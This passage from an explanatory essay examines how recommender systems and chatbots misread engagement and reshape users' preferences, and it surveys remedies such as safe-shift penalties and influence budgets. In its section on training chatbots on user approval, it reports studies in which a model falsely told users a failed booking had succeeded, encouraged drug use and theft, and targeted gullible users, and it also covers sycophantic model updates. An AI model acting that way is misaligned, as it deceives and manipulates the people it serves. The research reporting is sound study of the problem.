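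Crisp and Aylsworth are mainly concerned with wrongdoing, and whether a person accepts the process seems most relevant to that. It can explain why Maya has a complaint against her social media sites and Ricardo may not, even if both end up better off.

The view that a desire's history is mainly evidence also allows shaping people's desires for their own good, which parents can hardly avoid doing. Richard Arneson's *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006) discusses what makes desires good to form. It begins with Heathcliff and Catherine in *Wuthering Heights*, whose passion for each other wrecks several lives, including their own. Nobody manufactured that passion, and few desires could be more authentic, so a desire isn't good to have just because nothing was wrong with how it formed.

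Parents therefore need some other standard for choosing which desires to encourage. On the simplest desire theory, they should encourage whatever desires will be easiest to satisfy, which might include a love of daytime television. A historical test can rule out some methods, but it can't help them choose between television and music if they would encourage both in the same open way. Arneson defends an objective list theory, on which they should encourage desires for things that are worth having. By that standard, a way of forming desires is good if it tends to lead people to such things. Parents who aim at this may still raise a child who loves nothing but television, and a company that aims only at viewing time may happen to give someone a lifelong love of cooking.

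## How systems that learn from behaviour misread it

The company behind Ana's video app can't ask her about each of its millions of videos, so its software infers what she wants from what she has done, much as an economist would infer her revealed preferences from her choices. If she watched a video on impulse or out of habit, the software may treat that as a sign that she wants more like it.

### From behaviour to a recommendation

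Twitter users (the site is now X) publish about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred at most, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user and ranks them. "Keep people entertained" is too vague an aim to settle which post should come next, so platforms rank by something they can measure. The process has three steps, each with its own assumption:

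1. The system records clicks, viewing time, likes or ratings. This assumes that people do these things because they want the item.
2. It fits a model that predicts the same actions for items the person hasn't seen. This assumes that an item she is likely to act on is also one she will value.
3. It shows her the items with the highest predicted scores. This assumes that more of the measured behaviour means more benefit.

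Chatbots can learn from ratings in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a model that gives each answer a score *r*. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that probability is about 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Shirali (2025) points out in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* that this method assumes people's responses are consistent with their true interests. If raters like flattery, a flattering answer can outscore one that corrects their mistake.

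### A user in two minds

Much of the recent theory starts from a model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022). They assume that a platform's only aim is to make its users happy, so any harm must come from misreading behaviour rather than from greed. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps and refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

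In the model, an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2 share control of the user. If the current item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. Item *t* gives system 2 a net utility of

*I*ₜ*v*ₜ − *W*.

Here *v*ₜ is the value of the item, and *W* is what she would have gained by doing something else. *I*ₜ represents diminishing returns. In the simplest version, it is 1 while she still wants more and 0 once she has had enough.

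Suppose every video has a value of 2, *W* is 1, and Ana has had enough after five videos. Each of the first five gives her 2 − 1 = 1, so she gains 5 if she stops there. Every later video gives her 0 − 1 = −1. If system 1 keeps her watching through the fifteenth, her engagement triples, but her total falls to 5 − 10 = −5.

The full model makes the length of a session random. After each item, there is a probability *q* that system 2 still wants more, and each item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call its moreishness. On average, she views 1/(1 − *q*) items before she has had enough and *p*/(1 − *p*) afterwards. With the same values of 2 and 1, the averages are:

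| *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the fifth row, visits would leave her 4 worse off on average, so system 2 keeps her away. If a team kept making its videos more moreish, her sessions would lengthen from five items to ten, at which point she would gain nothing from them, and then she would quit. The last row also has ten-item sessions, but there she gains 10 because the videos hold her considered interest for longer. The team can't distinguish these two cases by session length alone.

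An average loss would make Ana quit only because the model assumes she predicts her own behaviour correctly. If she underestimates how long she will stay, she could lose 5 every evening and keep coming back.

Engagement can mislead even if system 1 plays no part. Suppose the app spreads each recipe over several short videos, so that *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 but the value of each video falls from 2 to 1.2. Ana now watches ten videos instead of five, but her gain falls from 5 to 2. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly best for users if no item is very moreish and all items have similar value. Moreish videos can also be better videos, and then some increase in *p* helps her. The platform therefore has to find out what kind of content it has, for example by checking whether people report being happier after longer sessions.

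The model assumes without argument that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, much as the experiment on phone limits relied on what people planned in advance. It also takes system 2's values as given. If a year on the app has raised the value Ana places on a video from 0.5 to 2, the model counts a gain of 1 where it would once have counted a loss of 0.5. A platform that corrected for impulse in this way would stop serving a craving she wants to resist but keep serving a manufactured taste she has come to approve of.

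### What it costs to correct the system

Users can try to teach a recommender by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali builds on the two-system model to work out when this is worthwhile. In one of his examples, someone wants calm music while she works, but she also likes a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. A system that maximises listening time will play the singer unless she turns those songs off often enough. Each time she does, she gives up whatever she would have got from the song.

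Let calm music be worth *r*(b) to her and the singer's songs *r*(a). When other users' behaviour makes the singer the default, she will steer the system only if the number of interactions she plans ahead for is greater than

*r*(b) / (*r*(b) − *r*(a)).

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 2, she needs to look just over one interaction ahead to steer the system. If the singer is worth 8, she needs to look more than five ahead, and if 9, more than ten. Users who don't look far enough ahead accept whatever the system offers, so nothing in their behaviour prompts the system to change. Steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, so users who give up often lose little each time, though small losses can add up over hundreds of sessions.

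Shirali finds that a button for signalling disinterest helps even if pressing it is slightly annoying. Suppose the singer is worth 8 and holds her attention for twice as long as calm music does, and the annoyance of pressing the button subtracts 1. The critical horizon then falls from 5 to (10 − (0.5 × 8 − 1)) / (10 − 8) = 3.5 interactions, because the button lets her show what she wants while refusing fewer songs.

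These results are purely mathematical, and they assume that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the system takes full account of her signals. If TikTok's ranking puts viewing time ahead of explicit requests, as the European Commission has preliminarily found, such a button would help much less there.

### Clicks don't measure how much people gain

A recommender can serve people badly even if they never act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose the best option in front of them. The platform shows two items at a time and records which one the user picks, if any, but not how much she values it.

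Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth a lot to a few fans and slightly less than nothing to everyone else, say 99 to one user in a hundred and −1 to the rest. A fan who clicks on a niche item gains about 99 times as much as someone who clicks on a popular one, but the platform records one click in either case. If fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most clicks by never showing niche items.

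The alternative that Besbes and his co-authors propose is to start by showing one item of each kind and to drop the niche ones if the user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan. They compared this with showing only popular items, in the limit where fans are very rare:

| Weight the platform gives each next visit, relative to the present one | Change in engagement | Change in users' utility |
|---|---|---|
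| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient platform could apparently make its users much better off on average while giving up almost nothing itself, but nearly all of the gain goes to fans of niche items. If one user in a hundred gains about 99, the average rises by about 1, while the typical user is no better off. The size of the effect therefore depends on the assumption that the rarest tastes are also the strongest. In simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, Besbes and colleagues still found large gains in utility when few people liked the niche items, though they had no data from a real platform.

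### What Twitter users said they wanted

These models show how engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct field test. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the site's ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Participants saw both sets of tweets in a random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

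Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets selected by the ranking to those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The ranking's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.37. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than without it. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what these users said they wanted, and it was misleading for political tweets.

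Milli and colleagues asked about single tweets on one occasion, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. But a later study of 715 American X users points the same way. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their own values (average correlation 0.30). But the values that the ranking promoted among those posts had a slight negative correlation with their own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a second study it disappeared for Republicans.

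Replies may explain part of this. The posts people liked or reposted usually matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values. People often reply to disagree. In code that Twitter released in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose Ana has a 10% chance of liking a friend's post and a 1% chance of replying to it. The post scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37. An infuriating post, with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.83 and ranks above it. If she then argues with its author, the system becomes more likely to show her similar posts. But Epstein and colleagues recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, and they say this explanation still needs causal testing.

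A system can also misread behaviour that somebody else prompted. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed their feeds, and their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The system may have mistaken a passing response for a lasting taste, but the campaign may equally have revealed tastes that people already had. We would expect higher engagement in both cases.

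### What people say can mislead too

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their answers to questions, because answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Answers can also be aspirational. Ana might ask for documentaries because she would like to be someone who watches them, then skip every one. A system that recommended documentaries because she asked for them would not satisfy her second-order desire to want them, since she still wouldn't want them.

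Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem. They interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To ease the pressure to look good, the researchers asked them to design a feed for an invented person. Participants chose better sources than an engagement-based feed did, and judged the result more satisfying. But people can easily choose worthier news for someone else than they would want for themselves. The researchers also deliberately left out people whose words matched their behaviour, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

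Sincere answers can also be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the topics that 698 users of a news service said they liked with those they clicked on. For 77% of them, the topic they clicked on most was one they had listed, but randomly swapping the lists between users still produced a match for 62%. The average overlap between listed and clicked topics was only 0.23. Someone who lists four topics and reads about six, two of them listed, has an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. Much of what these people read was missing from their lists, and they may well have been glad to find it.

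When Milli and her co-authors reranked each participant's tweets by stated preference, anger fell and happiness rose. Hostility towards participants' own political side also fell, but hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. The continued hostility towards opponents may be bad for public debate, though it doesn't show that users were wrong about which tweets were good for them.

When what Ana does conflicts with what she says, there is reason to doubt that her viewing benefits her, but the conflict doesn't show which of the two is mistaken. Agreement between them is better evidence of what is good for her, unless the company has influenced both, as in the case where it made her a proud "night owl".

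## How learning systems change the preferences they serve

The software behind Ana's app can change her tastes as well as misread them. If it is rewarded for her future viewing, it may score higher by giving her a new taste than by serving the one she has. An induced preference shift is a change that a system causes in the preferences of the people it serves.

### Two evenings of videos

Suppose the software scores each evening by what that evening's videos are worth to Ana at the time. She likes cooking at first, so two evenings of cooking videos score 0.5 each. A first evening of outrage videos, such as strangers shouting at waiters, scores only 0.3, but it gives her a taste for more, and a second scores 0.9.

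| Plan | First evening | Second evening | Total score | Worth by her first preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outrage | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Software that maximises the total will choose outrage. Each evening of outrage is worth 0.3 by Ana's original preferences, so she gets 0.6 over two evenings when she could have had 1.0.

The software can arrive at this plan without any description of Ana's tastes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that led to a higher total reward. If earlier users who saw outrage on their first evening went on to watch more, the program will show outrage to new users too.

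If the software optimized for only one evening, it would choose cooking, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Over ten evenings, it would choose outrage, which totals 0.3 + (9 × 0.9) = 8.4, against 5.0 for cooking. A product team can create the same incentive without reinforcement learning if it judges its A/B tests by how much people are watching three months later.

Outrage pays in this example because the new taste is more profitable than the old one. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that real tastes might differ in this way because a platform may have more material for some tastes than others, and because a strong taste may produce more engagement than a mild one.

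### When the reward function changes

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a model called a Markov decision process, in which one fixed reward function says how good each outcome is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to people whose evaluations change. Their model has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world.
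- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *A*, the actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
- *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), the reward for a step as someone in cognitive state θ would judge it.

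Ana has two cognitive states, one before she acquires the taste for outrage and one after. She can value the same evening differently in the two states, so anyone adding up the value of her evenings has to decide which state's values to use for each evening. The score in the two-evening case uses her state at the time, so it is the sum of *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) over the evenings.

Suppose that once Ana likes outrage, she values an evening of cooking videos at 0.2. By her later preferences, two evenings of outrage are worth 1.8 and two of cooking are worth 0.4, but her first preferences favour cooking. Carroll and his co-authors call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

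They measure a system's influence against what would have happened without it. Say Ana would otherwise have had a plain list of cooking videos, and her tastes would have stayed the same. A policy influences her if it changes the probabilities of her having various tastes over time. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best by that objective does so. The paper compares eight objectives, which give these results in Ana's case:

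| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Plan for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ana as she is on each evening | Outrage (1.2 against 1.0) |
| Final | Ana as she is at the end | Outrage (1.8 against 1.0) |
| Initial | Ana as she was at the start | Cooking (1.0 against 0.6) |
| Natural shifts | Ana as she would have been on each evening without the system | Cooking (1.0 against 0.6) |
| Constrained real-time | Ana as she is on each evening, but the system must not influence her | Cooking |
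| Myopic | Ana as she is now, considering only the present evening | Cooking (0.5 against 0.3) |
| Privileged | Whichever version of Ana the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version she could become, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as having no system | Cooking |

Most of these objectives seem to protect Ana, but they would also rule out some influence she might welcome. Suppose the unfamiliar videos had been of Handel's music, and she finds the first evening dull, at 0.3, and loves the second, at 0.9. The numbers are the same as before, so every objective that ruled out the outrage also rules out introducing her to Handel. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a case may not determine which objective is right, because a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. The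 privileged objective can treat the two cases differently, but only if the designer has already decided which taste is worth having.

The real-time objective counts new desires in full, as the simplest desire theory does, and the initial objective ignores them, much as Barry proposed. The initial objective can also trap people in attitudes they would have outgrown. In the paper's example, developers learn what a patient called Charlie approves of, then train a therapy chatbot to satisfy those attitudes for months. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

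An objective based on people's initial preferences can also lead a system to change those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The best policy by his initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this changes his preferences and makes him miserable.

The other cautious objectives have their own weaknesses. If outrage had scored 0.6 on the first evening, a myopic system would have shown it to Ana immediately. Judging by natural shifts assumes that people's tastes would develop well without help. The constrained objective and the demand for unambiguous improvement often permit only inaction, though the second would allow some influence. If Ana's first preferences had rated Handel at 0.5, equal to cooking, neither version of her would have objected to the change and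 one would have strongly favoured it.

Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a long period is close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to the final objective, because the answer may already have persuaded the person who rates it.

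Shortening the system's horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. The paper proves that, in a simple class of cases with one possible permanent change, a real-time objective always favours making the change if the average reward afterwards is higher than the best available without it and the horizon is long enough. If the system lost 10 points by changing Ana's taste but then scored 0.9 an evening instead of 0.5, it would make up the loss in 25 evenings. A shorter horizon would prevent this, but it would also hide slow harms. Clickbait, for example, raises viewing today but makes people distrust the recommendations later, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

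These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that failures are common. They also assume that we know how a person would evaluate everything in every state she might reach. The model can't directly represent Ana's wish that a company not reshape her tastes, because its reward functions don't evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

### Simulated users and real ones

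The 2022 paper tested the incentive on simulated users and represented their preferences as directions on a circle. The users gradually adapted their preferences to what they expected the system to offer. They also chose more predictably when their preferences pointed in certain directions, which made them easier to engage.

Over ten steps, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on average, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one. When the same choices were judged by the users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-term recommender had moved users with similar starting preferences a long way, into a single region of the circle, while the short-sighted one had moved them in the same way, but less.

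Carroll and colleagues designed an environment to reward steering people, and they warned that real preferences change in more complicated ways. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such harmful influence occurs in practice.

There is still little direct evidence from deployed recommenders. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system with an incentive to change people may not learn to do so. It may have too little data or training to discover that changing people helps it meet its objective, or it may settle on a strategy that is merely good enough. Outsiders can rarely check, because they need the platform's permission and the results could embarrass it.

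The experiments on leaving Facebook and cutting phone use show that using a product affects how much people want it later. They don't show that any recommender moves people towards the tastes that are most profitable to serve. To test that, a platform could randomly assign users to a recommender that maximises viewing over several months or one that maximises tonight's viewing. It could later offer both groups the same unranked selection of videos and compare their choices.

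### Chatbots that learn from approval

Developers can also train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. The model talked to users simulated by other language models. After each round, the researchers retrained it to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

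Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful ways to win approval. When a booking tool failed, it told users it had booked their ticket, or suggested they might not want to travel after all. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

In another setting, which resembles Ana's two evenings, users hadn't decided whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers arranged for those who tried it to have a good experience at first, which could improve their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users tried it.

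In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent on it, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The retrained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

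The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and their designers decided what they would reward. Williams and colleagues describe the smoking set-up as unrealistic, but think it plausible that a small minority of real users give feedback that would encourage harmful replies. Their results show what this kind of training can produce in a small model if such users exist.

A commercial chatbot has since shown a milder version of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in small-scale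 tests had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the new reward. The episode also isn't evidence that anyone's preferences changed.

People may approve of more than flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common severe problem was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

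Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the researchers also found that those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. This fits the worry about training on approval, but the tools flagged potential distortion rather than proven harm. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Some raters may have had good reason to be pleased, for example because they wanted help with a message they were dreading.

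In a small number of conversations, the distortion seemed to have had real effects. People who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot often regretted it immediately, and one wrote, "it wasn't me". But most people who had come to believe in conspiracies still did. A developer might catch the first problem by asking for ratings a day later. Later ratings wouldn't help with the second, because the person giving them would still hold the false belief, and the final objective has the same weakness.

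### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 3,534 adults in the UK to test how a chatbot's manner affects people. In the trials, 2,028 participants signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

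The researchers controlled how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Using thousands of paired replies, one warm and one distant, the researchers found a list of numbers, *v*, that made warm replies more likely when they added it at one layer and distant replies more likely when they subtracted it. In the trials, they changed the activations at that layer from *h* to

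*h* + λ*v*,

with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. With a high λ, the chatbot joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, and with a low one it was cold and formal. If the researchers had instead given it written instructions, participants might have talked it into a different manner. In a preliminary test, 297 people found that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

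The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two positive values of λ with the two negative ones in the four-week trial. All rows except the last two use points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
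| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | No detectable effect |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations, not statistically significant |

People's liking for the relationship-seeking versions faded. These versions were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, the researchers' main measure of wanting, increased by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the more relationship-seeking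 ones. People also felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the more relationship-seeking versions.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between wanting and liking, as in Berridge and Robinson's work on craving. The evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and someone can be sad that a pleasant routine is ending without craving it. The relationship-seeking versions were also still more engaging at the end. The researchers paid people to attend, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have kept coming back unpaid.

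As a check on what people said, the researchers let participants choose at the end between leaving at once and saying goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had finished a single session. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials, and on average the warm versions didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

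Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companions all peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people found a chatbot that claimed a life story off-putting. The researchers also used an automated grader to score 100 commercial and open models. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer. If both the grading and the measured peak are accurate, the warmth of typical chatbots was a little below the level that creates the most attachment.

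Over the month, 45% of participants came to like the chatbot more and to feel sadder when the conversations ended, while 23% felt sadder but liked it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person ended up sadder but liking the chatbot less. When they compared personal conversations with a warm version to political ones with a cold version, they estimated one more for every 11 people. The groups depend only on whether each person's estimated trend went up or down, so they include very slight changes along with serious ones.

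The warmer versions improved people's mood slightly right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, they had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, as measured by standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact. Because the study compared warm chatbots with cold ones, this result doesn't show that using a chatbot has no benefit. Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers suspect this reflects a missed benefit more than a direct harm, since the policy group did better than people who had only one session.

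The trial has other limits. It lasted only four weeks, and its model, Llama-3.1-70B, was much smaller than the leading ones. The model also became more inclined to agree with people as λ rose, so flattery may explain some of the apparent effect of warmth.

Even so, the increased intention to seek AI companions is direct experimental evidence of an induced preference shift. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on this intention a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. The shift wasn't a manufactured preference, because the researchers had nothing to sell. It would be one if a company that sells AI companionship chose its chatbot's manner the way the 2022 recommender chose what to show. The company could also cause the shift by accident if it kept whichever version people found most engaging in a first session. It would tend to choose a warm one, overestimate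 how much people would enjoy it later and increase their demand for more.

Some of that demand may rest on beliefs about the chatbot. On average, participants still saw it as more like a tool than a friend, but those who used the warm versions placed it 14 points nearer the "friend" end of a 100-point scale than those who used the cold ones. They also believed slightly more strongly, by 5 points, that AI systems are really conscious. If someone wants a chatbot's company because she wrongly thinks it cares about her, a desire theorist can discount that desire because it rests on a mistake. But that reason doesn't apply if she knows what the chatbot is and has come to want its company anyway.

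## Ways to limit manufactured wants in systems and in law

Companies could limit how much their software may change people's tastes, avoid rewarding the software for changing them, or ask people which changes they want. Governments could restrict the features that hold people's attention. Each of these proposals needs a way to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence, so each shares problems with the philosophical tests.

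### Limits on how far tastes may move

Carroll and colleagues showed in simulation that a recommender trained for long-term engagement would steer people's tastes, and they also tested a remedy. They chose some changes of taste that seemed unlikely to do much harm, called them safe shifts, and rewarded the recommender for staying close to them. They didn't try to define a good change of taste.

Their simplest safe shift is no change at all. The other is whatever change a person would undergo if the platform showed her random items. Ideally, they would compare her with someone who could see everything on offer and fully controlled how her own tastes developed. Nobody can observe such a person, but showing random items at least keeps the recommender from choosing what the user sees.

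The remedy values what a person watches by three sets of tastes: those she has at the time, those she started with, and those she would have developed with random items. The recommender maximises

*V*(now) + *a* × *V*(first) + *b* × *V*(random),

where *a* and *b* set how much the safe shifts matter. In Ana's two-evening case, outrage was worth 1.2 by her tastes at the time and 0.6 by her first tastes, while cooking was worth 1.0 by both. If random videos would have left her tastes alone, outrage scores 1.2 + 0.6(*a* + *b*) and cooking scores 1.0 + 1.0(*a* + *b*). Cooking wins if *a* + *b* is more than 0.5.

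Carroll and colleagues set both weights to 1. Over ten steps, their simulated users got these totals:

| Tastes used to value the items | Recommender trained for engagement | Recommender trained with safe shifts |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| First | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Engagement fell by about 30%, and the other two scores rose a great deal. The rise is unsurprising because the second recommender was trained to raise those same scores.

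A real company would also have to estimate people's tastes from their behaviour. The researchers tried this by training a model on what simulated users saw and chose, then using it to predict the effects of new recommenders. A safe-shift recommender trained on these predictions did almost as well as the one in the table. But the model understated the harm from an engagement-driven recommender trained the same way, predicting that its three scores would total 7.17 when they actually totalled 3.36. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

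This remedy would keep Ana from Handel as well as from outrage, since her scores for the two were the same. Ashton and Franklin (2022) make a similar objection in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They point out that users welcome some of the shifts a recommender causes, though they think penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising.

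### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would allow some influence and ration it. At each time *t*, they measure the gap Δₜ between the preferences a person can be expected to have with the system and those she would have under a baseline policy. They then set two limits:

- Δₜ ≤ δ_max at every step
- Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ *B* over the whole period

Suppose Ana's taste for outrage would stay at 20 on a 100-point scale under the baseline. The company sets δ_max at 4 points and *B* at 12 for the month, and considers three plans. The table shows each week's gap.

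| Week | Gradual rise | Jump that lasts | Repeated jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 8 |

All three plans stay within the limit for each step, but the lasting jump exceeds the budget. A changed taste adds to the total every week it lasts, even after it has stopped changing. A permanent gap of half a point would use up the 12 points in 24 weeks, so the budget's effect depends heavily on the length of the period.

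Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but in their formula it limits the distance from the baseline, so Ana's taste can jump by 4 points in a week and back again the next. Capping the weekly change in the gap would limit speed. With a cap of 1 point a week, only the gradual plan would pass.

The formula also compares average outcomes. If a policy were equally likely to raise or lower Ana's taste by 15 points, the average would stay at 20 and the policy would use none of its budget, even though her taste would be certain to change a lot. A company could fix this by measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging.

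Both safe shifts and budgets depend on the baseline, which is hardest to define for someone who grew up with the product. Say Leo is 16 and has used the app since he was nine. If we start the baseline from his present tastes, we treat them as natural, and a recommender that weakened his craving would use up its budget just as fast as one that strengthened it. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing a system against no intervention isn't enough when someone's existing path includes addiction.

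The company could instead try to estimate what Leo would want if he had never had the app, but this is hard because it has no record of him without it, and his friends had it too. Economists have compared American colleges that got Facebook earlier and later, but this kind of comparison gives an average effect, from which the company could infer little about any one boy's tastes. Limits on shift are therefore more useful for new users, or for a proposed change to the app, than for undoing an app's past effects.

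### Giving no credit for changed tastes

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt took another approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Outrage videos can raise the company's score by two routes. Ana may enjoy them that evening, and they may also change her tastes so that she watches more later. A path-specific objective counts the first route and ignores the second. As Ashton and Franklin describe it, the algorithm can't use changes in preference as a means to its end.

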